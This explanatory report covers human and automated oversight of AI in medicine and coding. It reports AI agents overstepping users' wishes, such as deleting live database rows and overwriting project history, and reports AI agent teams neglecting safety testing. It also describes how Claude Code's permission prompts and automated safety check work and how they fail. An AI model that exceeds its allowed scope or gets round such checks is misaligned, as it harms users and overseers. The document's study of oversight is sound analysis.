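The best-known measurement of unaided skill after exposure to AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancer, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk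 et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. It compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done on AI-free days in the three months after.

Before: 226 of 795 = 28.4%

After: 145 of 648 = 22.4%

The fall of 6.0 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds ratio was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89). The 19 doctors had 27.6 years' experience on average, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

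The doctors may not have lost any skill in the ordinary sense, since they still did almost half their colonoscopies without AI, and three months is a short time to forget the work of a career. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the software become less focused and less motivated without it, and they cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when the software was on. If they are right, more practice without AI might not help much, because these doctors were already getting plenty.

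The fall in detection may also have causes unrelated to AI. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity for patients on their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. The doctors may have been hurrying, and the study has no data on how long they spent looking. The new patients may also have differed in ways the researchers did not record. The centre with the highest detection rate at the start, 39.7%, had the largest fall, perhaps because its starting rate was unusually high by chance.

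The colonoscopies with AI are a reason to take these explanations seriously. Their detection rate was 25.3%, lower than the doctors had achieved before AI arrived, although that difference could be due to chance. In randomised trials, AI raises the rate by about 8 points. Something seems to have lowered detection both with and without AI, and busier doctors or different patients would do that. Budzyń and colleagues instead suggest that AI looked good in the trials partly because doctors in those trials had become worse without it.

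Whether the decline harmed patients is also uncertain. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, was almost the same in both periods (0.062 and 0.063 per colonoscopy), but they are so rare that the study could have missed a modest change.

A longer study in Japan found no decline. Okumura and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed one centre from 2021 to 2023, with AI in half of its examination rooms. They analysed 4,712 colonoscopies in matched patients, half with AI and half without. Among the 53 doctors, those with a high detection rate at the start continued to improve in colonoscopies without AI, and the others showed no significant change, according to the journal's *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). If exposure to AI steadily reduced skill, the loss should have been clearer after three years than after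 three months. But the study covered only one centre, and ordinary improvement over three years could have hidden a small loss.

A letter about the Japanese study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), suggests that the software distracts doctors with tiny growths. Doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often without AI as with it. That seems a large difference to attribute to distraction, and the patients in the two groups may have differed despite the matching. Either way, the finding concerns how doctors perform with AI and does not suggest that they became worse at working without it.

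The largest recent study, *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026), covers 334,000 colonoscopies at American veterans' hospitals. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at hospitals that received AI devices and slipped from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others. The study doesn't settle the matter either, because it did not test how well doctors who had the devices performed after losing them. An accompanying editorial expressed more concern about trainees, whose lack of skill might stay hidden until the devices were taken away.

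*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study and treats it as an early signal, which seems right. For dispensing, the worry that some staff have never done the work by hand is better supported than the worry about lost skill, because a hospital can confirm it by asking them.

### When an AI service is withdrawn

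An AI service can also become unavailable when it has no technical fault. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the order applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) reports that Anthropic disabled Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 the same day. The order covered only foreigners, but American customers lost access too, perhaps because a provider can't easily tell which of a customer's staff are foreign nationals.

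The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had added safeguards, according to Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Customers had been without it for 19 days, about half as long as Ascension was without its records but far longer than the one to three days that most hospitals plan for. They had no repair to track, and the length of the interruption depended on negotiations between a company and a government, so on 12 June they had no good basis for deciding whether to wait or to rebuild their systems around another model.

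The easiest fallback was probably an older Anthropic model, since the order covered only Mythos and Fable. But an older model may do the same task less well, and an agent that worked reliably with one model may make new mistakes with another. An organisation that had not tested the replacement beforehand would have discovered any such problems during real work.

A backup model from another company would protect a customer better against a fault at Anthropic than against a government decision. DW reports that OpenAI was also asked to limit its latest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners, so a customer that had kept that model in reserve could have found both unavailable for related reasons. Lancaster's hospital kept working because its two kinds of computer did not fail together, and a second AI supplier helps only if it does not fail at the same time as the first. The Commerce Department authorised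 release to specific trusted partners, so a few organisations may have been better placed than the rest.

The remaining fallback is people, and there have to be enough of them. Suppose an AI agent renews 10,000 prescriptions a month, and a pharmacist needs three minutes to do one by hand:

10,000 ÷ 30 ≈ 333 renewals a day

333 × 3 minutes ≈ 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours a day

A clinic would need two extra pharmacists every day, including weekends, while the agent was unavailable. Over 19 days the agent would have renewed about 6,300 prescriptions. If the clinic could spare only one pharmacist for eight hours a day, more than half of the patients would still be waiting when the service came back.

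## Experiments on how well people check automated work

Hospitals rely on people to catch the mistakes that automated systems make. Experiments can measure how many they catch, because researchers plant the errors. In the experiments on medicines, a second checker usually helped, but much less than it would if the two checks were independent. Correct advice from software helped people a great deal, but wrong advice often made them do worse than they did with no advice.

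### One nurse or two

Hospitals adopted double checks long before anyone tested them properly. A systematic review, *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, found only 13 studies, three of them randomised.

In *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018) randomly assigned 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses to single or double checking with a simulated patient. Double checking was better at catching a wrong vial, according to PSQH's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers*. A dose wrongly calculated from the patient's weight was harder to spot. Fourteen of the 21 double-checking pairs missed it, compared with 20 of the 22 single-checking pairs, a difference that NursingCenter (2019) describes as not significant. The trial may understate the benefit of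 double checking, because four of the single-checking pairs chose to double-check anyway.

*Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026) describes a newer and larger trial of independent double checks, in which two nurses each check the drug, dose and patient on their own. Eighty-two nurses from two children's hospitals took part in 41 two-hour simulations. They checked some sets of medicines alone and others with a partner, in random order. Across 1,160 doses, they had 640 chances to catch a planted error.

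Nurses caught 66.3% of the errors when checking alone and 77.7% when double-checking. After adjustment, the detection rate was 11% higher with a double check (95% confidence interval 1% to 21%), a smaller improvement than the two percentages suggest. If the two nurses' misses had been unrelated, the share of errors that both missed would have been:

0.337 × 0.337 = 0.114, or 11.4%

The actual share was 22.3%. The second nurse therefore caught about a third of the errors that one nurse would have missed, instead of two thirds. This is close to the 30% reduction that Patient Safety Solutions cites. Part of the shortfall is probably unavoidable, because some errors are hard for anyone to catch. If neither nurse knows that a dose is too high for a small child, a second check won't catch the error.

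Only nurses with at least five years' experience benefited, with detection rising from 63.2% to 82.5%. Among newer nurses it fell from 73.0% to 67.0%, which could easily be due to chance. The newer nurses also caught 26% more errors when working alone than as the first of two checkers. This suggests that some nurses take less care when they expect a second check, which psychologists call social loafing.

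Westbrook writes that nurses were 10% less likely to detect errors "when working in pairs than when checking alone". This presumably means each nurse individually, since the pairs together caught more. Westbrook wants hospitals to stop requiring double checks and let nurses decide when they need one. The trial supports this more strongly for newer nurses than for experienced ones. A stronger argument is that a double check added about five minutes to each set of medicines. Westbrook also cites an American children's intensive care unit that dropped mandatory double checks for high-risk drugs and saw no increase in errors or deaths among 4,417 children. That is reassuring, but deaths from a missed double check are too rare for a study of this size to rule out a small increase.

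### When the second nurse knows the first one's answer

In the 2026 trial, nurses had to check separately, which they rarely do on wards. Westbrook's team watched 298 nurses give more than 5,100 doses at a children's hospital whose policy required independent double checks for most doses. Only 1% of the required checks were independent. In 93%, one nurse told the other something that could influence the answer, such as the name of the drug. The error rate was about 72 per 100 doses with a double check and 71 without one.

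*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a 2026 review, says that a second nurse who already knows the first one's answer tends to confirm it. This is plausible, but the ward study was not an experiment, and it had too few independent checks to compare with the others. Nurses who double-checked when they didn't have to made fewer errors (odds ratio 0.71). A second opinion may help more when a nurse has a reason to want one, although nurses who ask for one may also be more careful in general.

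Some double checks are cursory even when people know researchers are testing them. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation with planted errors, participants completed a median of one of the seven items in the double check. Only 60% noticed that the name on the patient's wristband did not match the record. Busy wards are therefore not the only reason a second nurse confirms on the screen without looking at the drug.

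### Alerts in electronic prescribing

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, tested how people perform when software does some of the checking. They had 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degrees prescribe medicines for nine imaginary patients. Each patient's list contained one drug that was dangerous for that patient. For three patients, the software flagged it. For another three, the software gave no alerts, and the students knew it was not checking. For the remaining three, it failed to flag the dangerous drug and gave a false alert about a safe one.

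This design separates the two types of error caused by automation bias. An omission error is missing a danger that the software did not flag (not omitting a dose), and a commission error is following wrong advice, here by leaving out a safe drug.

| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students missed the dangerous drug | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Students left out a safe drug | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

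The students did this even though the researchers had told them that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check the system's built-in drug reference. They also overrode some correct alerts, which accounts for the 8.3%. They trusted the software too much, but they also had trouble telling good advice from bad.

The same figures suggest how unreliable the software would have to be before students did better without it. If it failed to flag a share *f* of the dangerous drugs, the share that students missed would be:

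8.3% × (1 − *f*) + 77.8% × *f*

This reaches 49.1%, the rate without alerts, when *f* is about 0.59. By this measure, software that missed half of the dangerous drugs would still be better than none. But the calculation leaves out the safe drugs that students withheld, and it assumes they would trust such poor software as much as they trusted the software they used.

The 77.8% may also overstate the effect of a missing alert, because every patient with a missing alert also had a false one. Since each list contained exactly one dangerous drug, a student who had dealt with the false alert may have thought the problem was solved and stopped looking. Testing missing and false alerts in separate cases would show how much this mattered.

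### Pharmacists checking tablets with AI

American pharmacists usually compare the tablets in a filled bottle with the prescribed drug before a patient receives them. A team at the University of Michigan built an AI system that identifies tablets from photographs. *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of the system with 30 pharmacists, who compared a photograph of each filled bottle with a reference image and accepted or rejected the bottle.

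Each pharmacist checked 100 bottles alone and 100 with the AI. Half the pharmacists saw only whether the AI judged the tablets' imprint, colour, shape and score line to match. The other half also saw a chart of 50 predictions showing how confident the AI was. The AI is normally right 98.46% of the time, but the researchers included extra images it got wrong, so its advice was right for only 79% of bottles.

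Even at 79%, the AI did not lower overall accuracy. Pharmacists made the correct decision 91.3% of the time alone, 94.2% with the basic AI and 93.1% when they also saw its uncertainty. Their accuracy varied widely between situations, as the table shows.

| Tablets in the bottle | AI's advice | No AI | Basic AI | AI with uncertainty shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Reject (correct) | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
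| Wrong | Accept (wrong) | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Right | Accept (correct) | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right | Reject (wrong) | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |

The most dangerous situation is the one in which the AI approves the wrong tablets. Lester and colleagues conclude that showing uncertainty protects against it, because pharmacists then rejected 83.3% of these bottles instead of 76.7%. But each pharmacist saw only two such bottles, and there were 15 pharmacists in each group:

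25 of 30 = 83.3%

23 of 30 = 76.7%

The evidence for the claimed protection therefore consists of two decisions. There is better evidence that the chart made pharmacists more cautious in general. They rejected more of the wrong tablets that the AI had flagged, and more of the right tablets that it had approved. Out of 1,000 correctly filled bottles that the AI approved, pharmacists who saw its uncertainty would reject about 59, compared with 8 for those who did not. This may still be worthwhile, since a needless second look does much less harm than the wrong drug, but the extra work would be noticeable in a busy pharmacy.

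In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*, Tsai, Kim and colleagues (2025) tracked the same pharmacists' eye movements. The pharmacists looked at the photograph of the tablets as often with the AI as without it, and they looked at both images for longer when the AI's advice was wrong. A failure to look therefore does not fully explain why wrong advice misled them. Lyell and colleagues describe a similar "looking but not seeing" effect in other experiments, in which people examined everything they needed to catch an error but still missed it.

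A later study by the Michigan team, *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026), tested when the AI should give its advice. This is much like asking whether the second nurse should know the first one's answer. Fifty pharmacists checked bottles in two ways. In one, they saw the advice before deciding. In the other, they decided first and saw the advice only if it differed from their decision. When the AI rejected the right tablets, pharmacists' trust fell by about 18 points out of 100 if they had decided first, slightly more than the 16 points it fell if they had seen the advice first.

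This experiment measured trust, not accuracy, so it doesn't show which order catches more errors. Kim and colleagues cite earlier experiments with conflicting results. In one, doctors made better diagnoses when the advice came after their own judgement, while in another, veterinary radiologists did better when they saw the advice first and rarely changed their minds afterwards.

### Wrong advice to doctors

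*Augmentation or erosion?* describes the experiment with the largest effects of wrong advice. Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 ratings were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggested rating was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better when the suggestion was wrong, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

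A simulation with 223 health professionals, cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, also found that wrong AI advice lowered accuracy well below the level people reached without help. According to the article, correct advice made an accurate decision ten times more probable, though presumably this figure refers to the odds.

Language models can explain their advice confidently and fluently, which may make their mistakes more persuasive. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers this plausible but found no direct test of it. Their wrong answers do mislead doctors, though. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which doctors using an advanced language model showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses, even when the model was wrong.

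Most such trials give doctors a written case. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a 2026 trial, is closer to ordinary practice because the AI listened to a simulated consultation and made suggestions while the doctor was still asking questions. It also found signs of overreliance. But it cites an earlier trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' reasoning, although the model did well by itself. Doctors in that trial seem to have underused good advice, much like the students who overrode correct alerts.

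Explanations may help if people can check them. In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, participants read chest X-rays with AI advice that was sometimes wrong. When they could verify the explanation, they looked back and forth between the wrong advice and the X-ray more often and were less likely to accept the advice without checking. They also rejected wrong advice somewhat more often, although the study reports this result only as context. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations in general do not reliably reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong advice. Both findings could be right, because a doctor can check an explanation that points to a spot on the X-ray but may have nothing to check in a persuasive paragraph.

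### Why people miss errors

Researchers have proposed several reasons why people miss a machine's mistakes. The mistakes may be too rare to keep people alert, people may be too busy, they may trust the machine because of its good record, or each person may leave the checking to somebody else. These causes often occur together on a ward, so experiments have to vary them one at a time.

Lyell and colleagues varied workload by using cases with either six or 17 pieces of patient information and by interrupting some students with a dose calculation. Neither change affected automation bias, which shows that people can over-rely on software without being overloaded. The result doesn't show that workload is harmless, because the longer cases were no harder than the short ones even without alerts, and the half-finished order stayed on the screen during an interruption, which made it easy to resume.

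The evidence on trust is suggestive but not conclusive. Dratsch and colleagues began with 10 correct suggestions but had no comparison group that started without them, so they could not measure how much those suggestions mattered. Kim and colleagues found that a correct prediction raised pharmacists' trust by about 3 points and a wrong one lowered it by about 16. At its normal accuracy, the AI would make one mistake in about 65 bottles, so trust would have plenty of time to recover. Lyell and colleagues cite research showing that people get worse at catching automation's failures as it becomes more accurate.

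Rarity could also explain that finding, because a more accurate system fails less often. To separate the two explanations, researchers could give all participants the same errors but tell half that the system is 99% accurate and the other half that it is 80% accurate. None of the medical experiments described here did this or varied how often errors occurred, so rarity remains the least tested of the four causes in this setting.

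*Redundant Automation Monitoring* is the clearest test of diffusion of responsibility, in which people do less because others share the task. Participants monitored an automated system either alone or with others. Those who shared the task made fewer cross-checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and even their combined results were no better than one person's. When team members expected feedback on their individual performance, they monitored about as well as people working alone, and the team outperformed a single person. The teams differed only in whether they expected this feedback, so neither workload nor the system's reliability can explain the improvement.

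People's effort also depends on how reliable their partner is. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* cites experiments in which people did not reduce their effort when their partner was only moderately reliable, and worked harder to make up for a poor one. People may therefore put less effort into checking a reliable machine, for much the same reason that they do less with a reliable colleague.

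### Teams of AI agents

AI agents can also leave checking to each other. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine running on the same model. In one task, they had to write a program to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient, but meeting both requirements was impossible. In the teams, a manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents.

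The teams' programs usually missed more sepsis cases than the single agents' programs did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was 35 or 36 points with two other models and 5 points or less with the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, so a more capable model did not always have a larger gap.

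Agents in teams tested the complete program less often and were less likely to fix a problem they had noticed. Across all the models, single agents caught an estimated 24 percentage points more sepsis cases than teams. Once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it, the difference shrank to 4 points:

(24.1 − 3.9) ÷ 24.1 = 84% explained

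This evidence is weaker than it looks because the researchers did not control which teams tested their programs. The language model that judged the agents' behaviour from their transcripts was also given each program's performance. In the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained the gap for only one model.

The researchers' changes to the teams are better evidence. Naming one coding agent as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, raised the share of sepsis cases caught by 26 percentage points. Adding a written safety specification brought the gain to 32 points, and this combination was the most reliable in both tasks. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every coding agent that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably help either.

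As with double checks, adding reviewers helped less than making one agent responsible for the result. But the causes may differ. People who loaf put in less effort, whereas Srinivasan and colleagues suggest that agents stay within their assigned tasks because training has taught them to follow instructions closely. Promising an agent feedback on its individual performance might therefore do nothing, while a clear assignment works. The study covered only Anthropic's models, so teams of agents built on other models may behave differently.

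### How far to trust simulations

People probably take more care than usual when they know researchers are watching, which would make these experiments overestimate how well people check automated work. Other features make them underestimate it. No patient is harmed if a participant approves the wrong tablets, and the students in Lyell's experiment had little experience of prescribing and could not talk to the patient or ask a colleague.

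The frequency of errors is a larger problem. The nurses in the 2026 trial met about 55 planted errors per 100 doses, and 24 of every 100 bottles in the Michigan experiment contained the wrong tablets. Lester and colleagues cite a dispensing error rate of 1.5% in practice. If 1.5% of filled bottles contained the wrong tablets, and the AI made its usual share of mistakes on them, the share of bottles with both errors would be:

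0.015 × 0.0154 = 0.00023, or about 1 in 4,300

An average American community pharmacy fills about 1,215 prescriptions a week, so at a rate of 1 in 4,300, its staff would meet such a bottle about once every three and a half weeks. Participants in the experiment met two in every 100. The true rate in pharmacies is probably even lower than 1 in 4,300, because the AI approves the wrong tablets only if it mistakes them for the prescribed ones.

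Pharmacists would probably miss a larger share of such rare errors than the 23% they missed with the basic AI. But an AI that is right 98.46% of the time gives wrong advice about one-fourteenth as often as one that is right 79% of the time, so fewer errors would get through even if pharmacists missed all of them. The simulations are therefore a poor guide to how many errors would reach patients, but they are more useful for comparing how much different displays or procedures help people.

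Trials in real clinics avoid the artificial setting but have other limits. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested a chatbot that helped prepare patients' consultations with specialists. The researchers could not distinguish the notes of doctors who had its help from those of doctors who did not, and they call this "compelling evidence" that doctors were not simply adopting its content. That seems too strong, because if the chatbot was usually right, doctors who copied its conclusions would write similar notes to doctors who reached their own. The researchers also did not plant wrong advice, so the trial did not test whether doctors would catch it.

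## How people supervise AI agents in use

Simulations with planted errors can only suggest how carefully people check a machine's work in everyday use. Two AI agents already in use provide more direct evidence. Anthropic's coding agent asks its users to approve individual actions, and the company has reported how they respond. In Utah, an AI agent assesses prescription renewal requests, and the state plans to reduce doctors' review of its decisions in stages.

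### Permission prompts in a coding agent

Claude Code is an AI agent that writes, changes and runs software on a programmer's computer. In manual mode, it shows a permission prompt before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts.

That figure alone doesn't show that users are careless, because if 99 of every 100 commands are harmless, someone who reads them all carefully will still approve about 99%. The comparison with plans is more informative. When Claude Code proposes a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39% of the time, so they are willing to object. A plan describes what the user wants done in ordinary language, while a prompt to approve a command may show a line of code for a step the user has never thought about. But a plan also contains more to disagree with, and users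 may reject one just to ask for changes, so differences in attention probably explain only part of the gap.

Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the approval rate at 93% and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The later figure of 97% could mean that users had become less careful or that newer models proposed fewer bad commands.

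Many users avoid the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing permission, a rule that lets the agent run certain commands without asking, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic reports that 5% of these rules allow any command, and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python. The second kind is hardly safer, because a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off.

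With these settings, no person reads the command before it runs, so the effect is similar to that of scanning a barcode taped to a doorframe. Using them isn't a workaround in the same sense, though, because Anthropic provides them.

### One dangerous command among many prompts

Anthropic's alternative is auto mode, in which an AI model checks the agent's actions and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or outside the user's systems. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user for approval. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on most individual and team subscriptions on 14 August 2026.

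The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study comparing the automated check with human approval. The testers knew that researchers were evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Approving the prompt did no damage because only its text had changed.

The testers blocked the dangerous command 13.6% of the time, and the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic also reports how often only one of them blocked a command, which is enough to fill in the whole table:

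| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated check allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

People often justify keeping a human in the process by saying that the human will catch what the machine misses. In this experiment, the testers rarely did:

Dangerous commands the automated check missed: 6 ÷ 116 = 5% caught by testers

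Dangerous commands the automated check blocked: 137 ÷ 937 = 15% caught by testers

The testers caught six of the 116 commands that got past the automated check. They would have caught about 16 if their misses had been unrelated to those of the automated check, and chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference (p < 0.01 on a standard test). The commands that the check missed were evidently harder for people too. Requiring approval from both for every command would have raised the share blocked from 89.0%, with the automated check alone, to 89.6%.

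This calculation treats the 1,053 commands as separate cases. If the researchers reused a small number of commands, most of the 116 misses may have come from one or two that everyone found hard, and the 5% would then be weak evidence about other dangers.

A check that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command, so the 89% also needs a false alarm rate beside it. In an earlier test on 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, according to Anthropic. That is low enough for ordinary work, but false alarms add up over a long session. Anthropic points out that about 10% of sessions at one customer, the software company Gusto, include a block, and calls this evidence that the check is doing real work. At the earlier false alarm rate, though, a session with only 26 checked actions would have about a 10% chance of containing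 a block even if nothing dangerous happened:

1 − 0.996²⁶ ≈ 0.10

Testers also did worse later in a session, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The automated check's rate stayed the same. Habit is the obvious explanation, since by then a tester had seen dozens of harmless prompts. But testers who don't read the prompts may also get through more of them, so the later group may have contained more careless people from the start. Placing the dangerous command at a random point for each tester and comparing testers who work at similar speeds would help separate the two explanations.

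Even so, this experiment is closer to real work than the tests of pharmacists and nurses in how rarely errors appeared. Each person met one planted error, without warning, among many routine requests, whereas the pharmacists and nurses met them constantly. The much lower detection rate fits the idea that rare errors are harder to catch, although reading computer commands is also a very different task from checking tablets.

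### What testers could not know

The testers were working in an unfamiliar test environment, where they lost nothing if a command deleted a database and may not have known whether the database mattered. Programmers working on their own projects have more reason to read a prompt and more knowledge to judge it. But the testers knew that researchers were evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. It is hard to say which effect is larger. Because each tester saw only one dangerous command, the study also can't show whether a few people are reliably careful or everyone is occasionally careful.

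The unfamiliar setting matters most for the 5% figure. Anthropic tested an earlier version of the check on 52 real cases in which its agent had gone further than the employee using it wanted, and the check missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

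Users know what they meant by their own instructions, so they should have an advantage over the automated check on these cases. Testers doing somebody else's task would have much less of one. Some of the 52 cases were collected because an employee had rejected the action, so people do sometimes catch them. Anthropic itself says that switching to the automated check is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

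Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

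Unlike the experiment, these sessions involved real projects, but users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have been doing different work. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not all sessions. If auto mode sessions were flagged more often over something trivial, a smaller share of those flagged would involve serious harm, even if the total amount of harm were the same.

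Together, the approval rate, the standing permissions and the experiment are strong evidence that people approve commands without much thought. The exact advantage of the automated check is less certain. Anthropic sells the product and benefits when it can run longer without interruption, so a replication by outside researchers, with programmers working on their own code, would be valuable.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

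Utah allows companies to test AI products under temporary exemptions from state rules. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, signs each exemption together with the relevant professional regulator. In October 2025 the office signed one with Doctronic, a company that runs an AI health assistant and offers video appointments with doctors. Doctronic's AI began handling prescription renewal requests from Utah residents in January 2026.

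The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* sets out the procedure. Patients prove their identity and photograph the label or bottle of their current medicine. The AI reads the drug and dose from the photograph, then searches a national network of pharmacy records for a more recent prescription. It asks what the drug is for and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and blood tests.

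If the AI finds the renewal appropriate, a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days goes to the patient's pharmacy. If the case is complex or the information conflicts, the AI passes it to a doctor. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can refer it to one of Doctronic's doctors.

The AI can renew prescriptions for only about 190 listed drugs, mostly for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled drug. After a limited number of renewals, the patient must see a clinician. These limits make the agent more like a dispensing cabinet with a restricted list than like a coding agent, which can do almost anything its user's computer can.

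### How doctors' review is reduced

The agreement has three phases. In phase one, which was to cover the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In phase two, covering the next 1,000 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal after the AI has issued it. In phase three, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month, and the cases the AI passed to a doctor are analyzed every quarter.

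The state has since made it harder to leave phase one. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now leaves phase one separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval. This is a clear improvement, because under the old rule, 250 patients who mostly took blood pressure tablets could have ended advance review for blood thinners too.

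But 250 prescriptions are still too few to rule out rare errors. Suppose the AI makes a serious mistake in 1.2% of renewals for a group of medicines. The chance that 250 renewals contain none is:

0.988²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05, or 5%

A group with a perfect record in phase one could therefore still have an error rate of around 1 in 80. Another 1,000 renewals without a serious mistake in phase two would suggest a rate below about 0.3%, but by the time a doctor finds a mistake in that phase, the patient may already have taken the wrong drug. In phase three, at least 90% of renewals would get no routine review by a doctor, so protection would depend mostly on the AI referring the right cases to a doctor and on the pharmacist noticing the mistakes it misses.

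### The first results

The state published results from the first five months in May 2026. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. In the remaining 9%, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. They agreed with 69% of the AI's decisions to pass on a case and considered the other 31% too cautious. For every 1,000 requests, that would be:

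| | Doctor agreed | Doctor did not agree |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 655 | 65 |
| AI passed the case to a doctor | 193 | 87 |

These results suggest that the AI did more than approve every request. If "too cautious" means that the doctor would have renewed the drug, doctors considered about 742 of the 1,000 requests suitable for renewal (655 + 87). A program that recommended every renewal would therefore have matched the doctors' decisions about 74% of the time, well below the AI's 91%.

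Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* adds that a second doctor reviewed the renewals the first had questioned. In 97% of recommended renewals, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. This figure is less impressive than it looks because second doctors reviewed only the disagreements, which could only raise the agreement rate. If they had also reviewed the renewals the first doctors approved, they would presumably have questioned some of those.

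Judging by the second opinions, the first doctors were probably noticing real problems in at least some of the renewals they queried. To get from 91% to 97%, the second doctors must have approved about two thirds of those renewals. If the queries had been random, the second doctors should have approved about 91% of them.

Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, because doctors found many of its referrals overly cautious. The state's office said it wasn't rushing to reduce caution. That hesitation seems right. Some of the 193 cases that the AI correctly referred to doctors probably look much like the 87 that it referred unnecessarily, so a less cautious system would likely renew some of both. The 91% figure also wouldn't describe the changed system.

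### What agreement does and does not measure

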